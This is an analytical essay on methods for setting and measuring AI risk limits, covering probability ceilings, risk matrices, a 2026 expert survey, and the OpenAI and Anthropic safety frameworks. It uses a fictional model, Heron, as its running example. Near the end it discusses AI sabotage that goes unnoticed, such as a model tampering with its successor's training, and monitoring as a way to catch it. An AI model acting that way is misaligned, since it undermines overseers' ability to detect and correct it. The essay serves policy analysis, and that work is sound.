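But backups can fail unnoticed. An update might switch off Heron's second filter, and the developer might not find out until the first one failed. Aircraft have the same problem. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in effect since September 2024, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could go undetected for more than one flight. It also makes necessary maintenance tasks part of the aircraft's official limits. A developer could likewise schedule separate tests of each safeguard.

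The comparison with aviation has limits. The FAA can accept a calculated probability up to about three times the ceiling as "on the order of" the required figure, whereas experts' estimates for AI-assisted attacks may differ a hundredfold. AI safeguards also have to withstand attackers who look for ways to defeat the backup, which is not a problem with failing aircraft parts. Concorde's regulators had an accident record to start from, which AI developers lack.

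Even the FAA does not use ceilings everywhere. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much to work out the probabilities. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. That seems a better model for the least predictable AI risks than a very small probability that nobody can check.

A ceiling can also fail if a risk is split into parts. Suppose Heron could help with an attack by 50 independent routes, each with a yearly probability of exactly 0.1%. Each route would meet the ceiling, but the chance of at least one attack would be almost 5% a year. The developer must either set the ceiling for all attacks together or divide it among the routes, as the Concorde regulators did.

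For a risk like the attack, a gate followed by a ceiling is probably the best of these methods. The gate shows that the unprotected model needs the strongest safeguards, even if the probability is uncertain. The ceiling, with a safety margin, shows whether those safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Ceilings alone are better for frequent harms such as biased rankings, where auditors can count the errors.

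### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Some decisions use no fixed score. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission add a use to the Act's list of high-risk systems if it poses a risk equivalent to or greater than the risk from those already listed. The criteria in Article 7(2) include the number of people affected, the effect on particular groups and how reversible the outcome is. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended several nearby articles in July 2026 but did not change Article 7.

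The Act gives no weights for the criteria. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in either the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines.

Suppose the Commission considers adding school counselling chatbots to the list, and their main danger is a leak of pupils' private conversations. It might compare them with exam scoring software, which is already listed. Scoring software is almost certain to misjudge some pupils, but they can usually appeal. A leak would be less likely but more serious, and its harm would be permanent. The Commission could reasonably conclude that the two risks are equivalent, or that either is greater.

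Leaving the weights open prevents a low rating on one criterion from automatically cancelling a high one on another, and lets the Commission consider facts that no scale includes. It also avoids adding two criteria together when they describe the same permanent harm, although the repetition may still influence the people making the decision. But two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

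The comparison also depends on the Commission's benchmark. If a new use only has to match the least dangerous one on the list, one lenient addition makes the next easier to justify. If it has to match the average, some systems may escape duties that apply to less dangerous ones.

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) describes Article 7's assessment as close to technology assessment, which studies the possible effects of a technology in general. Providers and some users later assess the particular system under other articles. A comparison without scores suits the Article 7 assessment because the Commission makes such decisions rarely and has time to take advice. This method would be much too slow for a company sorting hundreds of faults.

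Article 7 does not help with the attack because no developer sells a product for carrying it out, so there is no use to add to the list.

### Weighing a system's purpose

None of the five methods accounts for an AI system's purpose, but Gasiola and colleagues think the Act does. On their reading, lawmakers first weighed the harm to fundamental rights against the system's purpose, then weighed how much regulation would reduce the risk against the burdens it would impose. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is just as great in both cases, but a medical or safety purpose justifies a lower tier.

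In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), Novelli, Casolari and colleagues propose a way to do this weighing for a particular system. Working from drafts of the Act, they objected that it tied risk levels to broad areas of use. Their model could assign the same system a different risk level in each situation. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes a similar case for using scenarios.

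Novelli and colleagues borrow four factors from research on climate risk. They illustrate them with software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend:

- **Hazard** is the source of the danger, such as poor training data or a model whose workings nobody can inspect.
- **Exposure** covers what the hazard could damage, including defendants' interests and the principle of equality.
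- **Vulnerability** is whatever makes people more likely to suffer, such as poverty, or a judge who doesn't understand the software.
- **Response** means existing protections, such as a ban on using postcodes that reveal ethnic background.

The factors can strengthen each other. Biased data does more damage if the model is opaque, because a defendant's lawyer can't find the error. A scheme that rated the two faults separately and added the results might miss this.

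Assessors use hazard and response to estimate likelihood, and hazard, exposure and vulnerability to estimate severity. Hazard therefore affects both. This is legitimate if poor data makes errors both more common and more harmful, but an assessor may also raise both ratings simply because they are worried about the data.

A grid then turns likelihood and severity into one of the Act's four levels. With the estimates used above, and severities of moderate, serious and major, it would place Heron's three risks as follows:

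| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job ranking | Moderate | 90% | High |
| Leak | Serious | 25% | High |
| Attack | Major | 1% | Limited |

The grid has a serious weakness in handling rare disasters because it rates any major harm with a likelihood below 20% as a limited risk, for which the Act mainly requires transparency.

### Can a proportionality test correct the result?

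Novelli and colleagues don't stop at the grid. They check its result with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which compares the cost of restricting a system with the importance of the rights it threatens:

Weight = (I × W₁) ÷ (C × W₂)

Here, I is how much the restrictions interfere with the system's purpose. It is 1 for minimal-risk rules, 2 for limited-risk rules, 4 for high-risk rules and 16 for a ban. C is how important it is to protect the competing right in this situation, and W₁ and W₂ are the general importance of the principles on each side. The article suggests that a weight between 1 and 4 is proportionate. Below that range the rules are too soft, and above it they are too strict.

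In the article's example of the court software, the ban scores 16 and the other three values are all 4:

Ban: (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4

The ban is just within the range. But the same calculation also approves the high-risk rules, which score 4 for interference:

High-risk rules: (4 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 1

Both pass the test, so a court can't use it to decide whether to ban the software or regulate it. The test can only rule out the two lightest levels.

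For Heron's attack, the test might correct the grid's mistake. If the two principles are equally important in general, W₁ and W₂ cancel out. Protecting people from a mass-casualty attack has the highest importance, 16, so limited-risk rules have a weight of 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125, which makes them much too lenient. Only a ban, at 16 ÷ 16 = 1, is in the range.

However, C is supposed to reflect the size of the risk in the particular scenario. An assessor could lower it from 16 to 2 because the attack is improbable. Limited-risk rules would then have a weight of 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and pass. The low probability would count twice, once in the grid and once in the formula, and would cancel out the severity.

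Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assign compulsory numbers to rights in advance. They also accept that detailed scenarios could be a burden, at least at first, and think their model is more practical as a tool for organisations managing their own systems than as a replacement for the Act's categories. That seems right, because a hospital or court knows who will use its software and which people are vulnerable, and can learn a lot from discussing the four factors even if it never calculates a weight. The developer of a general-purpose model faces far too many scenarios to discuss the factors for each one.

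### From a risk tolerance to a test score

A developer needs something it can measure before anyone suffers harm. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, start with a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. They then translate it into two kinds of indicator:

- A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills.
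- A key control indicator is a measurable sign that safeguards work, such as the share of attempts to get round them that fail.

Each indicator has a threshold, and each threshold for the model's danger is paired with one for the protection its safeguards provide. If the model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguards must reach the paired protection threshold. If they can't, development stops until they can.

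Campos and colleagues say that risk tolerance should eventually be a product of probability and severity. But their examples cap the probability of harm above a stated size, which can treat two risks with the same product differently. Where nobody can quantify the damage, they accept a cap on the probability of a described event, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

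To connect the tolerance to the indicators, the developer breaks a harmful event into steps and estimates each one. Suppose Heron's developer has a tolerance of 0.1% a year for a mass-casualty attack and uses this simple model:

Yearly risk = chance of an attempt × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the attempt succeeds with Heron's help

Experts put the chance of an attempt at 5% a year. They judge that if Heron scores 60% on a test of laboratory skills, an attacker with its help would have a 20% chance of success. For simplicity, we assume that attackers stopped by the safeguards always fail.

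No safeguards: 5% × 100% × 20% = 1%

Safeguards that stop 90% of attackers: 5% × 10% × 20% = 0.1%

The paired thresholds are therefore a test score of 60% and safeguards that stop at least 90% of attackers. If a score of 80% meant a 40% chance of success, the safeguards would have to stop 95%. Any two of the tolerance, the test score and the strength of the safeguards determine the third.

Campos and colleagues observe that developers often have few safeguards to choose from, so the model's abilities are the main thing they can vary. If the best available safeguards stop 92% of attackers, the developer can tolerate a chance of success of up to 25%, since 5% × 8% × 25% = 0.1%. It could continue past a score of 60%, but would have to stop well before 80% unless it found better safeguards.

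Risk also depends on conditions outside the company. If attempts became twice as common, Heron's risk would double even if the model and its safeguards stayed the same. The framework therefore recommends tracking external indicators, such as growing use of AI by criminals.

The connection between a test score and real harm is the weakest part. The framework suggests that developers use structured surveys of experts to establish it. For example, experts could decide which hacking tasks a model must complete before it adds 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company. Those tasks then become the test, so a score corresponds to an estimated increase in real risk. But experts may disagree widely, and Campos and colleagues admit that such connections are difficult to establish with current methods.

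Their fictional example shows how a required safeguard can miss part of the risk it is meant to limit. A model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have the third level of protection against theft on a published scale. This is meant to keep the yearly chance of causing about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. However, protection against theft does not stop an ordinary customer from misusing the model, so the developer would also need a threshold for its filters and account checks. The framework does list such controls separately.

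The tolerance can also work as a budget shared across all of a developer's risks. The developer might allow most of the total to come from cyberattacks, because coding ability is valuable, and leave little for biological attacks. This would change who is most at risk without changing the total, so an overall limit also needs separate limits for harms that differ in gravity or irreversibility.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops this approach in six steps and applies it to cyberattacks. For each scenario, it estimates how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to be completed and how much harm would result. It criticises current company policies for setting thresholds for a model's capabilities but not for risk.

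Even capability thresholds can be missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 16% on how well it turned its risk tolerance into measurable indicators. The developer had named tests that could reveal dangerous abilities but had not set the scores at which it would have to add safeguards.

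## What goes wrong when risks are rated in categories?

Organisations that lack the numbers for a probability ceiling often use a risk matrix instead. This is a grid of probability and severity categories in which each cell has a score or a colour, usually green, yellow or red.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) examined these grids mathematically and found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox defined the true size of a risk as probability multiplied by severity, so his results show how poorly a matrix can reproduce expected harm.

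### A smaller risk with a higher score

A risk matrix might divide both probability and impact into five equal bands between 0 and 1. Band 1 runs from 0 to 0.2, band 2 from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. The assessor multiplies the two band numbers to get a score.

| | Probability | Impact | Score | True product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.41 (band 3) | 0.41 (band 3) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.17 |
| Risk B | 0.39 (band 2) | 0.59 (band 3) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.23 |

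Risk B is more than a third larger than risk A, but A has the higher score because both of its values are just above the bottom of a band, while both of B's are just below the top of one.

Wide bands also give very different risks the same score, which Cox calls "range compression". The experts' earlier estimates of the yearly chance of an attack using Heron, the fictional general-purpose model, differ a hundredfold but all fall in band 1. If safeguards cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.05%, the score would stay the same. On the British government's probability scale, that cut would move the risk into the lowest band, which ends at 0.2%. But that band includes both a 1-in-1,000 chance and a 1-in-a-billion chance.

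A manager who tries to lower scores may therefore buy the wrong safeguard. With an impact of 0.7, cutting the probability from 0.79 to 0.61 leaves the score at 16, while cutting it from 0.61 to 0.59 lowers the score to 12. The first cut prevents nine times as much expected harm as the second. Cox concludes that managers can't use categories like these to allocate resources effectively.

Rating each event separately can also hide harm that accumulates. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small spills would count as negligible in severity. The matrix would then rate the first leak as medium risk and the second as high,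 even though the first loses more than five times as much fuel. A chatbot that often gives slightly harmful advice could get too low a rating for the same reason.

In some cases a matrix does worse than guessing. Consider a grid with only two bands on each axis, divided at 0.5, and a set of risks whose probability and impact always add up to 0.75:

Probability 0.35, impact 0.40: low and low, so a low risk. True product 0.14

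Probability 0.10, impact 0.65: low and high, so a medium risk. True product 0.065

Every risk rated medium in this set is smaller than every risk rated low. Using the matrix to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would therefore always give the wrong answer, while tossing a coin would give the right one half the time. The problem arises when more severe risks are less probable, as is often the case with general-purpose models, where minor errors are common and disasters are rare.

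### Which cells can be red?

Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that it makes fewer of these mistakes. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains his proofs, sets out three rules:

- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- If probability and impact rise together, a risk must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red.
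- Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least where the colour is red or green.

Under these rules, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Otherwise, a score of 9 could be red and a score of 6 green, and the larger of risks A and B would be green.

A red cell also can't be in the lowest band for probability or for impact. The lowest probability band runs down to zero, so it includes a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome on the scale. That risk has a smaller product of probability and impact than many risks in the green corner, where both are low.

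A three-colour matrix with three or four bands on each axis can satisfy the rules with only one colouring. Every cell in the lowest band of either axis is green. The top corner is red, covering one cell in the three-band grid and four in the four-band grid, and all other cells are yellow.

This means that the worst possible disaster must be green if its probability is in the lowest band. A regulator who wants strong safeguards against mass-casualty attacks, however improbable, would colour that cell red, as the gate in the previous section does. The regulator would be rejecting Cox's premise that the size of a risk is probability times impact, not making an arithmetical error. But readers of the matrix need to know this, or they will assume that every red risk has a higher expected harm than every green one.

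Many published matrices break the rules without any such reason. A review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology examined 30 oil-industry papers that recommended risk matrices and included an example. Most of the examples were coloured inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

### Why ranks can't be multiplied

Multiplying ranks to produce scores is a problem even in a well-coloured matrix. Krisper explains why using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which shows who beat whom but not by how much. Temperatures in Celsius form an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful. Weights and probabilities form ratio scales, on which it also makes sense to call one value twice another. Only ratio scales support multiplication, and a severity rating from 1 to 5 is usually ordinal.

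One way to see the problem is to change the numbers while keeping the order. Krisper lists several ways of numbering five levels, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both put the levels in the same order, but they can rank the same two risks differently:

| Risk | Numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest likelihood, highest severity | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 16 = 16 |
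| Second-lowest likelihood, middle severity | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The rare disaster ranks second under one numbering and first under the other. Krisper also lists a numbering that starts at 0, under which the disaster scores 0 × 4 = 0 and seems to pose no risk.

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds ranks instead, which suits its roughly logarithmic scales for severity, exposure to the hazard and the driver's control over it. But its levels have unclear boundaries. One level of exposure covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. If a situation arises eight times a year, a manufacturer could argue for either level. It would have a strong reason to choose the lower one, because that can lower the safety class, and Krisper estimates that dropping from the strictest class to the next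 can halve the development effort.

### Do raters agree?

The calculations so far assume that assessors put each risk in the right cell. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) examined ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute the differences to people's worldviews, beliefs and social circumstances, which assessors seldom state. Training can correct a misreading of the scale, but it will not make people with different values agree on what counts as serious. Assessors are unlikely to agree more about new AI risks, which are less familiar than leisure hazards.

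Describing probability in words adds to the disagreement. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpret verbal descriptions of probability very differently even when they have guidelines on what the terms mean. It also reports an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard, in which 75% of answers on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4. When answers cluster like this, most of the five levels do little to separate one risk from another.

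Similar disagreements arise over AI incidents that have already happened. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database's curators often give the same incident different severity ratings because they have incomplete information. People who rate future harms have even less information, and they also have to estimate a probability.

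### The 2026 survey of AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to rate AI risks on one severity scale. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

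The survey covered 24 risk domains, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated severity only in domains they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each domain, they divided 100 points among five severity levels to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

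The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including these four:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Limited restrictions at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Severe restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference |
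| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Near-total loss of rights for up to millions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Loss of all rights for millions across continents | Global democratic collapse |

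Placing these harms side by side implies a dollar value for each. At the bottom of level 3, one casualty equals $1 million. At the bottom of level 5, a million deaths equal $100 billion, or $100,000 each. The six-level scale by Wisakanto and colleagues mostly used $10 million per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries in a row may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

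The financial column also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but the researchers raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. One participant thought it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. A $20 billion loss in one year falls in the gap, but five such years add up to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic.

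### What the experts predicted

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The five domains with the highest average severity were:

| Domain | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
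| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points in every domain under pragmatic mitigations. The chance of catastrophe was still at least 5% in all 24 domains and above 10% in five. Those five were the three shown in the table at 11% or 12%, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

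These reductions are hard to interpret. The description of the mitigations was only a sentence long, so one expert may have imagined a few company policies and another a strict international treaty. Risks that started high also had more room to fall.

The averages in the second column are calculated from ranks, as if the levels were evenly spaced. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" gets an average of 3, and so does one who puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic", although the second forecast is far more alarming. Competition between developers has the same average as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is almost five percentage points lower. The catastrophe percentages are more useful because they don't depend on the distances between levels.

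### How to read a 10% chance of catastrophe

Experts in this survey were told to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the survey's data. A domain could therefore count as catastrophic because of a $100 billion loss in which nobody died, so a 10% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 10% chance of a million deaths.

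It would also be a mistake to combine the domains' probabilities, because the domains overlap and one crisis could set off another. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, could belong under either weapons or dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but this calculation assumes the risks are independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers against inferring one.

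The 95% interval for the panel's average on dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and individual answers varied much more. Experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially from misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no historical record. Some participants argued that current AI systems have no goals of their own, while others thought harm from misaligned AI was unlikely but could be sudden and catastrophic.

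The survey is good evidence of what this panel believed in late 2025, before the models of 2026 came out, and of where its members disagreed, but it is much weaker evidence of how often catastrophes will happen. Of the 826 experts the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and other participants nominated themselves. People worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. About four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. Each expert also rated their own specialism, which they may consider more dangerous than outsiders do.

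Experts in AI risk are not necessarily good at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. But in one tournament, a catastrophe was defined as 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

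In a summary for the public, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". This is convincing if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but much less so if it is a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy.

### Better scales and more raters

Concrete examples, such as "nationwide internet blackout" instead of "severe disruption", make raters more likely to have the same thing in mind. But examples help only with harms that the scale includes. The survey asked about the welfare of AI systems, but none of its ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI. Experts struggled to answer, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts.

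Replacing a word such as "likely" with a range such as 5–25% removes the ambiguity but leaves the errors caused by wide bands. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant who defends matrices, points out that Cox recommended using them with caution, not abandoning them, and that the example in Cox's paper defined its categories poorly. Clearer definitions would probably reduce disagreement between raters, but the matrix put risks A and B in the wrong order even though its categories were defined exactly.

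Krisper would drop the categories. Assessors would give a plausible range for each quantity, and a computer would simulate thousands of combinations to produce a curve of possible losses, much like Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. This avoids the errors that bands cause, but the curve can be no more reliable than the ranges used to produce it, and for an AI-assisted pandemic the range might span a factor of a hundred.

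One compromise is to keep the matrix but base it on forecasts that people can check. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), by two researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, proposes this for public warnings. Forecasters estimate the probability of different levels of severity, and the matrix turns those estimates into a warning level. The paper also includes a method for evaluating the warnings afterwards. Storms are frequent enough for such evaluations to show whether forecasters are too cautious. The same approach could work for AI service outages or biased rankings, but not for disasters that have never happened.

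Averaging the scores of several raters helps cancel out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove an error that most of them share, and it can hide real disagreement. If four people rate a harm 2 and four rate it 5, the average of 3.5 matches nobody's opinion. Publishing all eight ratings would show the split and prompt someone to ask what caused it.

### Using only the order

Another response is to treat severity ratings as ranks rather than quantities, which *AI Harmonics* aims to do. Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, made in March and April 2024, that record the type of harm and the group affected. They ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists at 1 to the general public at 9, then calculated a score between 0 and 1 for each type of harm. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest,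 at 0.51.

The method ranks victims without regard to how severely they are harmed, so an artist's death would have a rank of 1 and a minor inconvenience to the general public would have a rank of 9. Vei and colleagues describe their order as illustrative and let users choose another, but the score for political and economic harm can be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order.

The ranking of harm types stayed almost the same when the researchers made smaller changes, swapping up to five random pairs of neighbouring groups. When they randomly deleted 80% of the annotations, the most and least serious types still kept their places. The result is therefore stable if people broadly agree on the order, though the order itself could be wrong.

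The score also does not avoid arithmetic on ranks. With nine groups, the formula simplifies to:

Score = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ 9

Averaging ranks treats every step between ranks as equally large. If half the incidents of one type of harm affect the lowest-ranked group and half affect the highest, the average is the middle rank, 5. A type of harm that always affects the middle group gets the same score, even if harm to the highest-ranked group is a hundred times worse.

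A comparison that really uses only the order looks at the chance of reaching each level or worse. Suppose experts make these estimates for two of Heron's risks:

| Level reached, or worse | Risk C | Risk D |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90% | 85% |
| Substantial | 60% | 50% |
| Severe | 30% | 25% |
| Catastrophic | 12% | 8% |

Risk C is worse on every row, so it is the greater risk for any numbers assigned to the levels, as long as the numbers rise with severity. If D's chance of catastrophe were 15% instead of 8%, knowing the order of the levels would not be enough to tell which risk is greater. The developer would also have to decide how much worse a catastrophic harm is than a severe one.

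## Who sets the limits in practice, and have they changed decisions?

The company that builds a general-purpose model usually decides how much worse a catastrophic harm is than a severe one, and how much risk of either to accept. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and limiting the most severe risks from their models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the research group SaferAI, twelve companies kept the promise and six did not.

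California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The state is therefore enforcing limits the companies wrote themselves, and it is still unclear what would legally count as a violation.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, in three areas. An earlier version also had low and medium tiers, which OpenAI removed because they did not affect its decisions. The current wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using the definition of Critical in September 2026.

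| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice to create a known threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
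| AI self-improvement | Is worth a good mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human researchers, or keeps AI progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

A High model makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and a Critical model creates a new one. The tiers differ mainly in novelty, although OpenAI expects that a new biological threat at the Critical level could kill millions.

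OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Self-improvement is an exception, because a High rating there requires only better security.

A panel of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one year at a time, so the group has limited independence from the people it advises.

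The framework has no number for "sufficiently minimize". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written when the current version came out, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a separate document that sets out how the company meets Californian and EU rules. In biology and cybersecurity, its upper two tiers closely match High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*, but it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of severe harm, and the financial threshold in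 the *Frontier Governance Framework* is less than a hundredth of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Five tests for what to track

OpenAI tracks a risk under the *Preparedness Framework* only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" means that nobody could cause the same harm as easily, as cheaply or to the same extent with the tools of about 2021. The table applies these five tests to the three risks of Heron, the fictional general-purpose model from earlier sections.

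| Test | Biased ranking of job applicants | Leak of users' intimate data | Help with a mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly | Yes, by testing related skills |
| Severe | No | No | Yes |
| Net new | No | No | Yes, if novices could not get such help before |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | No | Yes | Yes |

A harm passes the last test if people would feel it at once, or if nobody could prevent it after the event that causes it. A slow harm fails if society still has time to correct it. The test differs slightly from irreversibility. A month-long national power cut would pass because its effects are immediate, even though engineers can restore the supply.

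Discrimination fails several of the tests, and most other harms to rights fail the severity test, which covers only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. This is reasonable for a faulty CV-screening tool but less convincing for mass surveillance or a stolen election, which would be among the gravest harms on most human-rights scales even if they killed nobody.

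In 2025 OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under its framework. It said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. SaferAI's researchers point out that OpenAI did not explain how the excluded risks fail those criteria.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* covered manipulation again a year later, because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no tiers for manipulation. The company argues that tests before release are less suited to the problem, and prefers to watch for influence campaigns afterward.

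### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Other harms are covered by Anthropic's usage rules and its research on social effects. For each capability threshold, the policy sets out Anthropic's own plan and what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do.

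| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training get significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as those it has now | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A well-funded team can make a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred top specialists | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments | Show the same for well-funded attackers, probably with much better security |
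| AI with access to sensitive systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that AI will not commit such sabotage |
| AI can replace the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and check all critical development work, improve security and get an outside review | Show that even states and the company's own chief executive could not misuse the model |

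The second threshold comes closest to stating how severe the harm must be, because Anthropic means weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. None of the thresholds includes a probability.

Irreversibility appears in the third. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the chance of catastrophe, which it says would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. On this definition, better monitoring can make a harm reversible, because staff who found that a model had tampered with its successor's training could retrain the successor.

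Doubling the pace of progress is also more demanding than it may sound, because yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together improve training ninefold in a year. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Anthropic still makes these decisions itself. Earlier versions of its policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee it, and the company describes its current governance commitments as similar. It must now also publish regular Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified.

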